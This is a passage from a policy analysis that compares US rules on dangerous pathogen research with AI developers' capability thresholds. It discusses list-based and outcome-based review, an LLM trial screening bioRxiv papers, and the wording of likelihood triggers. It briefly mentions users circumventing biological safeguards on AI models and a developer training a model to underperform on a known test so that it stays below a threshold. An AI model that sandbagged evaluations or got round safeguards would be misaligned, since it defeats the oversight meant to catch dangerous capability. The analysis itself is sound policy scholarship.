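| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that research could give pandemic potential | Four | Could the result significantly threaten public health? |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven | Could the work have significant negative societal consequences? |

### What each design misses and what it catches needlessly

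An agent list is easy to apply because a laboratory knows whether it works with Ebola virus, and a university administrator can check without understanding the experiment. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and think lists remain useful for controlling who may possess whole organisms. They object to using lists to anticipate new dangers, because a list can give officials a false sense of security about everything not on it.

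The 2012 list, for example, omitted the SARS and MERS viruses, although the government paused funding for certain studies of both in 2014. A list also cannot name an organism that nobody has made yet, and it fits poorly with modern biotechnology, which often transfers parts of one organism to another. A National Academies panel led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman had therefore recommended in 2006 that biosecurity measures focus on the properties that make pathogens dangerous.

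The 2012 policy could also require review of trivial work, because the seven effects had no minimum size. Even a slight increase in the stability of a listed bacterium counted as one of them. Reviewers could decide that the project was not DURC, but the review still took time.

The 2024 policy filled the largest gap by covering any pathogen that might gain pandemic potential in humans. It still missed experiments that made an unlisted crop or livestock disease worse, because Category 1 required a listed agent and Category 2 concerned human pandemics. Some of the extra coverage was broad, since using or transferring an enhanced pathogen counted as a Category 2 outcome even if the laboratory was testing a vaccine against it and had no plan to change it.

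The 2026 policy has no agent list, so it also covers the crop disease, but it requires much more screening. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must check all their life-sciences research against the definitions. Many harmless projects will match an outcome in those definitions. For example, when researchers adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can study a treatment, they alter its host range. Whether they may do the work then depends almost entirely on a judgement about its possible consequences.

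The 2026 list may also fail to cover some wholly new agents. Most of the outcomes describe a change to an existing agent, such as "enhancing", "increasing" or "altering" one of its properties, and a wholly new virus has no earlier version for comparison. The NSABB's 2007 list included generating a "novel" agent, but the corresponding outcome in 2026 refers only to eradicated or extinct agents. Under a footnote, creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, does count as making an agent more harmful. This suggests that the U.S. government intends a broad reading, which agencies could apply to other new organisms. This matters for AI because some models can now propose genomes that do not exist in nature.

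### A trial on published biology

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much ordinary biology these categories might catch. The researchers collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts for agents, techniques and policy terms, using the 2024 policy and a list from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls. The search found 2,361 matching papers, or 4.5 per cent.

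The researchers then gave the 1,000 most recent of these papers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. It scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine for DURC, three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five that the researchers devised for sensitive technical detail. The model repeated the scoring three times with the criteria in different orders, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

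The model's assessment flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the threshold for DURC, 142 for pandemic potential and 53 for technical detail; some papers met more than one. If the other papers from the keyword search were similar, about 550 of the original 52,713, or roughly 1 per cent, would be flagged. The often-repeated figure of 52,000 therefore describes the keyword search, not the much smaller sample the model assessed.

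As a check, Sharma and colleagues had the model also score 500 bioRxiv papers that the search had not selected. These averaged 0.02 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 for the selected papers. This is mildly encouraging for agent lists, since most papers without the listed terms seemed to have little dangerous content. But a low average can hide a few serious cases, and nobody checked the model's scores against human judgement on a large scale.

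A flag is also weak evidence that an experiment would fall under the American rules. One example in the model's instructions is a paper comparing how H5N1 strains from humans, cattle and mountain lions spread among hamsters. The instructions give it 4 out of 5 for altered host range and 3 for enhancement, although its title mentions no alteration. The government's lists concern what an experiment does to an agent, but a model that follows this example will also flag studies that only monitor existing viruses.

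The nine DURC criteria used by Sharma and colleagues do not match the nine outcomes in the 2024 policy, and the paper labels them inconsistently. For example, "D4" means altered host range in one place and enhanced transmissibility in another. Sharma and colleagues also measured how closely GPT-4.1's repeated ratings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and only eight reached the looser standard of 0.67. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the selected papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average.

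The researchers suggested that bioRxiv let authors declare sensitive content, that biosafety committees use automated screening to decide which projects need expert attention, and that AI developers use it to choose what to leave out of training data. They did not claim that the flagged papers were dangerous or their authors careless. The scores differed between runs and between models, so they are better suited to setting priorities for human reviewers than to deciding what anyone may publish.

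### Two lists for AI

Pannu and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed using the biological lists to decide what evaluators should look for in AI models. They reasoned that scientists and officials had already spent years identifying which research results could do the most harm. For each result on the government's list, they described what an AI model might do to help produce it. For example, an experiment that alters host range corresponds to a model that can design changes allowing an animal pathogen to infect people.

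Pannu and colleagues advised against building AI capability tests around particular pathogens, for the same reasons that agent lists had worked badly in biology. They also objected to the general question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", which they considered ambiguous and hard to apply to anything except a language model. That question could miss accidents, in which a researcher who means no harm uses a model to create something dangerous.

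Pannu and colleagues used the seven older effects in their 2024 preprint, but replaced them in the 2025 journal article with the 13 outcomes of the 2024 policy, nine in Category 1 and four in Category 2. This gave their list an order of priority. They recommended testing first for the Category 2 capabilities, because a pathogen that spreads between people can cause harm far beyond the release site. A toxin or a pathogen that does not spread may kill many people, but the damage is self-limiting.

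They called the list illustrative, and most of the capabilities on it were still in the future. By their count in 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated and validated only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Researchers had also explored the design of more toxic molecules, but only on computers.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work on the ethics of technology at the French research organisation CEA, wanted to apply DURC to all generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), they started from the NSABB's seven categories of 2007 and looked for a digital counterpart to each. For example, tools that verify content took the place of immunity, and people who rely on AI took the place of a susceptible population.

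They considered the objection that pathogens exist in nature while AI systems are human inventions, and replied that the modified H5N1 viruses were human inventions too. They concluded that research on generative AI, including large language models, can count as DURC, but they did not want to prohibit it. Their recommendations included standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, better training data and hidden watermarks in AI-generated text.

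The table compares their list with the 2024 version of Pannu and colleagues' list, since both have seven entries.

| Effect in biology | AI capability, according to Pannu and colleagues | Counterpart in language models, according to Grinbaum and Adomaitis |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Designing greater virulence | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupted immunity | Designing viruses that evade existing immunity | Models improve faster than fact-checking and watermarking tools |
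| Resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection | Designing resistance, or genetic sequences that screening would miss | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour |
| Greater stability or spread | Designing or predicting how a pathogen survives and spreads | Disguised malicious code, and harmful text produced too fast for people to control |
| Altered host range | Designing changes that let an animal pathogen infect people | Lower costs allow more people to misuse models |
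| More susceptible population | Designing agents that affect particular groups | Growing dependence on AI makes abuse more damaging |
| Extinct agent revived (in the 2007 version, also a new agent) | Helping with the laboratory work of making a pathogen, or automating it | New kinds of harm, and automated attacks |

### Trying the lists on two kinds of model

The two lists perform very differently on a general-purpose chatbot and on a genome-design model, which is trained on genetic sequences and produces new ones.

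Most of the capabilities on Pannu and colleagues' list involve designing or predicting a biological property. Evaluators can ask a chatbot questions about these, but it would most obviously contribute by explaining, planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Pannu and colleagues mention that kind of help explicitly only once, beside the outcome of making a dangerous pathogen, although nearly every experiment on the list would require it. Evaluators can use the list to identify the harms that matter, but they still need to measure the chatbot's uplift separately.

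A chatbot could also operate a specialised biological model for someone who does not know how to use it. Testing either model alone could miss a dangerous capability that arises only when the two are used together. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues found that none of the few existing studies had assessed such combinations.

The list suits a genome-design model better, because such a model is built to produce the kinds of change the list describes. But evaluators cannot test it by asking it questions. The evaluation of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, instead used tests adapted from ProteinGym, an existing set that measures how well models predict the properties of proteins. A good score shows that a model predicts known cases well, but not that a new genome would work. Making the genome to find out could itself cause an accident.

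A model's capabilities may also change after testing. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic team that excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, from a genome model's training data. Within weeks, other scientists had further trained the open model on such viruses. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights would therefore have to test what the model could do after modification as well as at release.

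Grinbaum and Adomaitis's list has the opposite problem, because almost any capable chatbot meets its criteria. Several entries describe a model's circumstances, such as the cost of copying it or the public's dependence on AI, so two chatbots with very different abilities could get the same result. Some of the comparisons with biology are also loose. A wider host range in biology means a pathogen can infect more kinds of victim, but in the digital version it means more people can carry out attacks.

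The definition behind the list is also loose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis use a version of DURC that covers work that "could be directly diverted and/or pose a threat", whereas the 2012 US policy required both direct misapplication and a significant threat. The wider definition can easily include all of generative AI, but it removes the limits that set DURC apart from dual-use research in general. The proposal's purpose was partly political. The two researchers thought that calling language models DURC would show how seriously society took them, which a label can do even if it does not help a developer choose between two models.

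Only one entry on the same list, the general one on new kinds of harm, seems to fit the genome-design model, which does not write phishing emails or disinformation. Yet a tool for designing viruses is much closer to the original concern of DURC than a chatbot is. The list is strong on cyberattacks and fraud, which Pannu and colleagues do not cover.

Pannu and colleagues' list is the better starting point for biological thresholds, because it keeps the harm that the government was worried about and changes only the means of causing it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis kept the structure of the government's list but applied it to a different harm. Pannu and colleagues call their capabilities "generic", though, and do not propose a threshold for any of them. They say that evaluators must still turn the capabilities into standard tests with thresholds set in advance.

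A list of dangerous capabilities will also restrict legitimate users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had used its models in ways that circumvented biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm. A developer that restricts these capabilities therefore needs an exception for researchers, like the vetted access in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

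### Whether the biological rules apply to AI models

Both proposals borrow from the biological rules voluntarily. Those rules have included little about AI models, although the drafters of the two most recent policies did consider in silico research, which is done entirely on computers.

According to Pannu and colleagues, the White House science office's May 2024 policy set requirements for laboratory work and recommended oversight of computational models that could enable someone to design new biological agents or enhanced pandemic pathogens.

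A separate executive order on AI, issued by President Biden in October 2023, went further by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. Developers have since built genome models that exceed this threshold, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational (in silico) research "unless it involves an entity of concern". Such research includes building models and using them to design novel forms of biological agents. Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country that the U.S. government has designated as a concern, or if a designated institution or person conducts it outside the United States.

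The exemption ends when a scientist proposes to build what the model designed. If a federally funded laboratory uses an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, the design work is exempt, but a proposal to create the virus falls under the policy, just as it would if a person had come up with the idea. The government could not fund creating the virus if that work met the definition of DGOF research. A university in a designated country could not receive federal money even for the design work.

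The White House science office must also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no power to restrict AI models. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, taking new technology into account, but AI can change a lot in that time.

### The case for the exemption

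The Congressional Research Service points out that scientists have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design before they know whether it is useful or as dangerous as the model predicted. Many designs may not work at all. If the government treated every dangerous-looking prediction as a dangerous experiment, it could stop researchers from studying a threat on a computer, the only setting where no accident can release it.

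The exemption also protects much useful work. The same kinds of model help scientists design drugs and understand proteins, and there is no accepted test for which models are too dangerous. Under a prohibition, a university might have to judge a general research tool by the worst thing any future user could do with it.

The government can also intervene before a design becomes an organism. The policy itself covers laboratory work, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a scientist usually needs to make a new design. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence.

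### The case against it

Critics of a purely physical safeguard point out that information can be dangerous before anyone acts on it. The 2026 policy itself includes an "information hazard" in its definition of negative consequences and requires researchers to consider informational risks. An exemption for work that produces only information is hard to reconcile with that definition.

The exemption also depends on computer predictions being less informative than experiments, and that difference may be shrinking. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that biological models can increasingly predict a virus's host range and the effects of its mutations, which scientists previously had to study in animals. It also states that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could help someone improve the fit between a virus and human cells. Language models trained on genomes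 have already helped scientists generate new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which has raised concern about similar work on small viruses with pandemic potential. If a prediction is good enough to replace an animal experiment, the rules could require review of the experiment but not of a computer study that gives the same answer.

Screening is least reliable for new sequences, where AI makes the greatest difference. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current tools might not detect new sequences designed by AI. The November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models. It also applies to recipients of federal funding, while a published design or model is available to everyone. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues called DNA screening critical but insufficient, because a published design could guide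 people in countries that do not require screening.

Bloomfield and colleagues, including several members of the same group, made a broader case in *Science* that year, under a title calling for governance of AI and biosecurity. Sharma and colleagues cite the article, along with other work, for the view that rules written around agents and pathogens do not cover AI outputs such as new protein designs. This criticism applies less to the 2026 policy, which has no agent list. But the exemption leaves much the same gap, because the rules do not cover a protein design until someone plans to make the protein.

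The exemption is easier to justify for general tools than for projects with a dangerous aim. A model that predicts how proteins fold has many uses, and reviewing every version would achieve little. A project to design a more transmissible human virus has a narrower purpose, which a reviewer could recognise from the proposal without testing any model. The government could keep the general exemption and still require review of computational projects that seek one of the four Category 2 outcomes of 2024. This would not cover private developers who take no federal money, but it would close the gap that lets federal funds pay for designing a virus that they cannot pay anyone to make.

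## How likely the danger must be before review is required

A review policy needs a likelihood threshold as well as a list of dangerous results, because almost any work on a virus could, with bad luck, make it more dangerous. Requiring review for every experiment that might do so would cover most of virology, but requiring it only for those certain to do so would cover very little, since scientists run experiments to find out what will happen. American officials have tried to set a threshold between these extremes with phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" and "substantial risk". These phrases are the best evidence for critics who call the rules vague.

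### The trigger in the P3CO framework

From 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the P3CO framework to decide which proposals needed a special review before it funded them. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is both "likely highly transmissible" and likely capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people, and also "likely highly virulent" and likely to cause significant illness or death.

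An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is a pathogen with pandemic potential that researchers produce by enhancement. The organism they start with need not have that potential itself. Pathogens that circulate in nature do not count, however dangerous they are.

The funding agency referred a proposal to the department's reviewers if it determined that the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP. The reviewers could examine only what an agency referred to them, so which proposals they reviewed depended largely on how agency staff interpreted those words.

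HHS exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and the development and production of vaccines, which can involve making fast-growing strains. These exemptions depended on the purpose of the work. A laboratory that made a fast-growing strain to study how viruses grow might have needed the review, even though making the same strain for a vaccine manufacturer was exempt.

The definition also combines several uncertain judgements. Suppose an official thinks an experiment has a 50 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. If it does, the official sees a 50 per cent chance that the new virus could spread widely among people, and a 50 per cent chance that such a virus would also cause severe disease. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. A colleague who considered each condition separately would find each as likely as not, and might refer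 a proposal that the first official let through. The framework does not specify which method to use.

### Two diagnoses in January 2023

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its report, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), concluded that HHS had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. HHS had referred agencies to a 2016 NSABB report for examples, but GAO found that the examples only repeated the definition. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean that an ePPP was more likely than not, and others that it was certain.

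HHS and CDC officials accepted that the framework's wording was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, had written its own guidance instructing staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that the framework needed clarifying.

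By September 2022, HHS had reviewed only three proposals under the framework. All three concerned influenza and came from NIAID, and NIH had first funded two of them in 2013. The low number might mean that agencies were missing proposals they should have referred, or equally that they were correctly applying a narrow definition. GAO said HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, but did not claim to have found a missed one. It recommended that HHS work with its agencies to write down a standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and pointed to a review that the NSABB was already conducting.

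In a draft report that its members discussed nine days after GAO published, the NSABB (2023) raised a different objection, that the definitions were too narrow because they covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus that spread very easily but was only moderately virulent could fall outside them. The board wanted review of work reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen that was at least moderately transmissible, at least moderately virulent, or both, if the pathogen was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. Members endorsed the draft with minor modifications, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*, and NIH published the final version on 6 March.

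Under this proposal, much of the difficulty would have shifted to deciding what counted as a "severe threat". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) objected that a programme manager would have to judge severity at the start of the process. It thought the department's reviewers should do so at the end.

The board also wanted to remove the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. In an earlier draft, NSABB (2022) reasoned that assessors should consider what an activity could produce, whatever the context, and that urgent work should get a faster review instead of none.

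But the board kept the words "reasonably anticipated". Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, applauded that language and said research needs this oversight if a dangerous pathogen is a "reasonable possible outcome". That is a lower threshold than either of the readings GAO had heard. An experiment with a 30 per cent chance of producing an ePPP would probably need review under Inglesby's reading, but not under a reading of "more likely than not".

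GAO's criticism therefore remained unanswered. The NSABB did recommend detailed guidance and a federal office to help institutions judge cases consistently. Both would probably have reduced disagreement, but the board also proposed a much wider definition, which would have given officials more borderline cases to judge.

### Boston University's chimeric coronavirus

A dispute in October 2022 had already shown how differently people could apply the P3CO definition. Researchers at Boston University wanted to know why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder illness than earlier strains, so they tested a hybrid virus that combined omicron's spike protein with the rest of an older strain. Gillum and Vogel (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while omicron killed none.

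Newspapers focused on the figure of 80 per cent. The university replied on its news site, The Brink, that these mice were unusually susceptible and that the original strain killed 80 to 100 per cent of them (*NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain*, 2022). It concluded that the research had made the original virus less dangerous and involved no gain of function.

The university said it had not told NIAID about the experiments in advance because it had paid for them itself and saw no gain of function to report. Federal grants had helped to develop the tools it used. The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work.

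NIAID took a different view of the university's duty. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research* reported that Emily Erbelding, who directed NIAID's division of microbiology and infectious diseases, said the institute should have heard about the experiments beforehand. NIAID could then have sent the work for departmental review if it met the definition of an ePPP. She did not say that it did. NIAID said it had neither reviewed nor funded the research, and NIH said it was examining whether the work had met the criteria for review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to probe Boston University's research involving lab-made COVID-19 strain*.

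The definition does not resolve the disagreement. An ePPP results from enhancing "a pathogen", but HHS did not specify which parent strain reviewers should compare a hybrid with. The Boston virus was far deadlier in mice than omicron but no deadlier than the original strain, so whether it appears enhanced depends on which parent they choose.

It was also unclear what the mouse results meant for people. A potential pandemic pathogen has to threaten humans, and Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* suggested that the researchers might not have considered the mice a close enough model for humans.

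The P3CO test concerned what people could reasonably anticipate before the experiment began, but the university based its defence on what the experiment had found. The hybrid would probably be mild if omicron's spike explained omicron's mildness, but it could be much more lethal than omicron if something else did. The researchers did the experiment to find out which was true, so they could not confidently exclude either result. Anyone who compared the hybrid with omicron and took "reasonably anticipated" to mean really possible had grounds to ask for a review.

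The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reached the same conclusion as the university about similar research of its own. According to CBS News, it approved the work through internal committees and did not consider it subject to P3CO. An FDA spokesperson said the work aimed to design vaccines, a purpose that might have exempted it anyway. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of such research, was concerned that the funding agency had not identified the Boston study as possible ePPP research.

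Clearer wording might not have brought the Boston study before HHS, because the framework applied only to proposals for HHS funding. On 20 October, NIH wrote to the university to ask why the researchers' paper cited five NIH grants. The university answered that the researchers were right to cite two equipment grants but had cited the other three by mistake, according to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) agreed that the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain, but thought the uproar had exposed loopholes that allowed experiments to go unnoticed.

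### The wording of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 policy kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" but finally defined it. The phrase covered any outcome that scientists with relevant expertise would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were not confident it would happen. It excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

This was an improvement because it ruled out the reading that required certainty, and almost certainly the one that required better than even odds. A 30 per cent chance would now clearly count, but a 2 per cent chance might not, because one expert could call it non-trivial and another highly unlikely.

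In 2026 the U.S. government reused this definition almost word for word, but attached it to the phrase "has the potential". It also replaced a single boundary, between ordinary research and research that needs review, with two. Research is "potential DGOF" if it "could potentially result in" one of the seven listed outcomes. An independent body must review such research before an agency funds it, to make sure that it is not DGOF. Research is DGOF, and ineligible for federal money, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. Both categories include only research that "could" have significant negative societal consequences, and the policy sets no minimum likelihood for those consequences.

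"Seeks" is the clearest of these words because it depends on the researchers' aim, not their chance of success. A plan to make a dangerous virus more transmissible meets that part of the definition even if it will probably fail. But researchers could describe the same experiment as an attempt to learn whether a mutation affects transmissibility, and reviewers would then have to estimate the risk.

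The policy does not define "substantial risk". Some reviewers will judge it by probability alone and place research with a 5 per cent chance of greater transmissibility in the reviewable category. Others will also consider the size of the harm and conclude that a 5 per cent chance of creating a virus that could start a pandemic is substantial, so the government should not fund the work. Under P3CO, a disagreement like this determined whether a proposal got an extra review, but under the 2026 policy it can determine whether the research gets federal money at all.

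Other passages make the lower boundary harder to find. Under the policy, researchers should halt a federally funded project that has not been through the independent review if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Read literally, that means a non-trivial likelihood that the work could potentially have a dangerous outcome. The policy also allows agencies to fund potential DGOF research after review, yet it describes the required risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. The drafters probably meant that the plan should change an experiment until it no longer raises the concern, but a university lawyer could reasonably be unsure which statement to follow.

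The new process should reduce some of the variation. A single body will review proposals for every agency, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Agencies must also publish guidance with review standards, where they could define "substantial risk". That would not settle the Boston question, because the 2026 outcomes still refer to enhancing "the biological agent" and do not specify what a hybrid should be compared with.

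### How practitioners read the 2024 policy

University biosafety officers usually have to apply these phrases before any federal reviewer sees a proposal. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) examines how 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists understood the 2024 policy. They met for a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, about seven months before the policy was due to take effect. Participants discussed DURC on the first day and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential on the second, mostly in small groups. The researchers recorded the sessions and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

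Participants supported the policy's aims but complained about its wording. One asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" and "reasonably". Another said that laboratories at their university routinely altered the host range of low-risk organisms, and feared having to review every *E. coli* on campus. Several expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently, and one said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this".

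The complaint about "reasonably" came even though the policy defined "reasonably anticipated". Either the definition had not reached the people who needed it, or its phrase "non-trivial likelihood" did not help them enough. One participant suggested borrowing from intelligence analysts, who state their level of confidence in their assessments. Others wanted real cases, with an explanation of what had caused concern in each, so that they could show scientists why a project needed review.

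One participant did not want tighter definitions because they worried that people would argue over words and lose sight of the policy's intent. Another thought the 2017 definitions had been "more clear-cut", which is hard to reconcile with GAO's criticism of them. The P3CO framework may have seemed clearer to universities because federal agencies, not the universities, decided which proposals to refer.

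The study is good evidence that experienced staff found the policy confusing, but weaker evidence about how they would have applied it. The organisers invited participants through professional networks and chose quotations to illustrate common themes. They did not report giving all participants the same proposals and counting how often they agreed, and GAO did not do this either.

Two reviewers would probably agree that a plan to make bird flu spread between mammals needs review under the 2017 rules and that a study of a harmless yeast does not. The Boston study, the FDA's decision and the workshop all suggest that they would agree much less often on cases in between. An agency could measure this cheaply by giving 50 old proposals to several institutions and comparing their decisions, ideally before penalties depend on them.

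### The wording of AI thresholds

AI developers also use terms that are open to interpretation. The industry's shared threshold depends on whether a model provides "significant" help, and Anthropic's current policy depends on whether catastrophe becomes "significantly more likely". These words describe the size of an effect, whereas "reasonably anticipated" describes the likelihood of an outcome. A developer therefore needs to decide both how much uplift is too much and how sure it must be that a model provides that much.

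Suppose a company regards 20 percentage points of uplift on a laboratory task as significant. It runs a trial and estimates the uplift at 15 points, but because the trial is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27. The company has therefore not shown whether the model crosses the threshold. The model needs safeguards if they are required unless the company can rule out the danger, but not if they are required only when the company proves that the model is dangerous.

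Developers have recently taken the more cautious approach in important cases. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether its model Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with the stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

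OpenAI used similar language about computer hacking in August 2026. It said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). More than three weeks later, on 1 September, it designated the model Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

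| Rule or finding | Words that trigger action | Likelihood required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3CO framework, 2017 | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP | Not defined | Review by HHS |
| 2024 policy | "Reasonably anticipated" | Non-trivial | Review |
| 2026 policy, potential DGOF | "Could potentially result in" a listed outcome | Probably non-trivial | Independent review before funding |
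| 2026 policy, DGOF | "Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome | "Substantial risk" not defined | No federal funding |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra | Developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous level | Depends on the strength of its tests | Stronger safeguards or controls |

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than any of the biological triggers. It would include outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely, which the 2026 definition of "has the potential" excludes. In practice, developers rule out outcomes on imperfect evidence, and each company judges when the evidence is good enough.

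Developers can set a low bar partly because they can still release a model that meets it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 despite its doubts, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days after designating it Critical, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A mistaken "cannot rule out" costs money and inconveniences some users. If the US government prohibited funding for every experiment whose danger it could not rule out, it would end a great deal of useful biology. A developer that committed to halting at a red line would face the same problem and would need to say much more precisely how likely the danger had to be.

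The judgements also come at different times in the two fields. An official reading a proposal for a virus that does not yet exist has to predict both what the work will create and what harm it could do. AI developers mostly test models that are already trained, so they can repeat a test, try different questions and compare a model with its predecessor.

Testing a finished model removes only part of the uncertainty. Evaluators still have to infer from harmless tasks whether a model would help with a real weapon, much as biologists infer from mice or ferrets what a virus would do in people. By the time evaluators have an answer, the model already exists, and someone could steal or misuse it. Some oversight in biology also happens after work has begun. Under the 2026 policy, biologists must stop at once if their work may meet the definition of DGOF, and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

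### In defence of vague standards

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Participants in the Reno workshop recognised that precise rules become outdated quickly in a fast-moving science, and that a standard based on expert judgement can cover techniques nobody had thought of when officials wrote it.

A numerical threshold would not necessarily help, because nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a new experiment will produce a pandemic pathogen. If HHS had required review above a likelihood of 10 per cent, a researcher who wanted to avoid review could have estimated 9 per cent, and an official would have struggled to prove this wrong. Developers can also evade precise AI thresholds. If a developer must add safeguards when a model scores 80 per cent on a known test, it could train the model to do slightly worse on that test without reducing the model's ability to help with a weapon.

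These are good reasons for not reducing the trigger to a number, but not for leaving it unexplained. People can roughly predict how courts will apply words such as "reasonable" because judges publish their reasons and later judges follow them. The P3CO framework produced only three decisions in about five years, and HHS did not publish how its reviewers had applied the criteria, so officials and universities had almost nothing to learn from. The NSABB recommended sharing a summary of what had determined each funding decision, and the practitioners in Reno made a similar request for case studies.

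AI developers are better placed to build such a record because they often publish the evaluations behind their decisions. For example, readers can examine why Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its CB-2 threshold and debate whether that was right. But no company has to follow another's decisions, so each developer could settle on a different meaning of "significant".

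## How much risk the rules accept

Reviewers can agree that an experiment is dangerous and still disagree about whether to allow it. To settle the disagreement, they need a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk a decision-maker will accept in return for expected benefits. A tolerance can be expressed as a number, such as a one in a million chance of a pandemic each year, or in words. The American policies on pathogen research express it only in words, so people drafting AI thresholds cannot borrow a figure from them. However, scientists on both sides of the gain-of-function dispute did calculate the risk, and the government paid for an independent analysis.

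### What the policies require

Under the P3CO framework, HHS's reviewers applied eight criteria to research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. They considered whether:

- independent experts had found the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justified the potential risks;
- any feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk;
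- the researchers and their institution could work safely and securely, and respond quickly to accidents;
- the researchers would communicate their results responsibly;
- the type of funding allowed continuing oversight;
- the research was ethically justifiable.

Only the requirements about benefits and safer methods limit the amount of risk, and neither sets a numerical limit. The first compares the risk with the expected benefits, and the second compares it with the risk of other methods. An experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic could pass the first if reviewers expected enough good to come of it, and the second if no safer method could answer the question. The Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the Nazi doctors' trial, also sets no numerical limit on risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already drawn almost the same two requirements from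 it in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

The U.S. government took a different position in 2026. Its policy states that there are "clear cases" in which the potential benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". Reviewers no longer weigh the merits of each dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) project, because the government has already ruled out the whole category. It published no estimate of the risks or benefits behind that decision.

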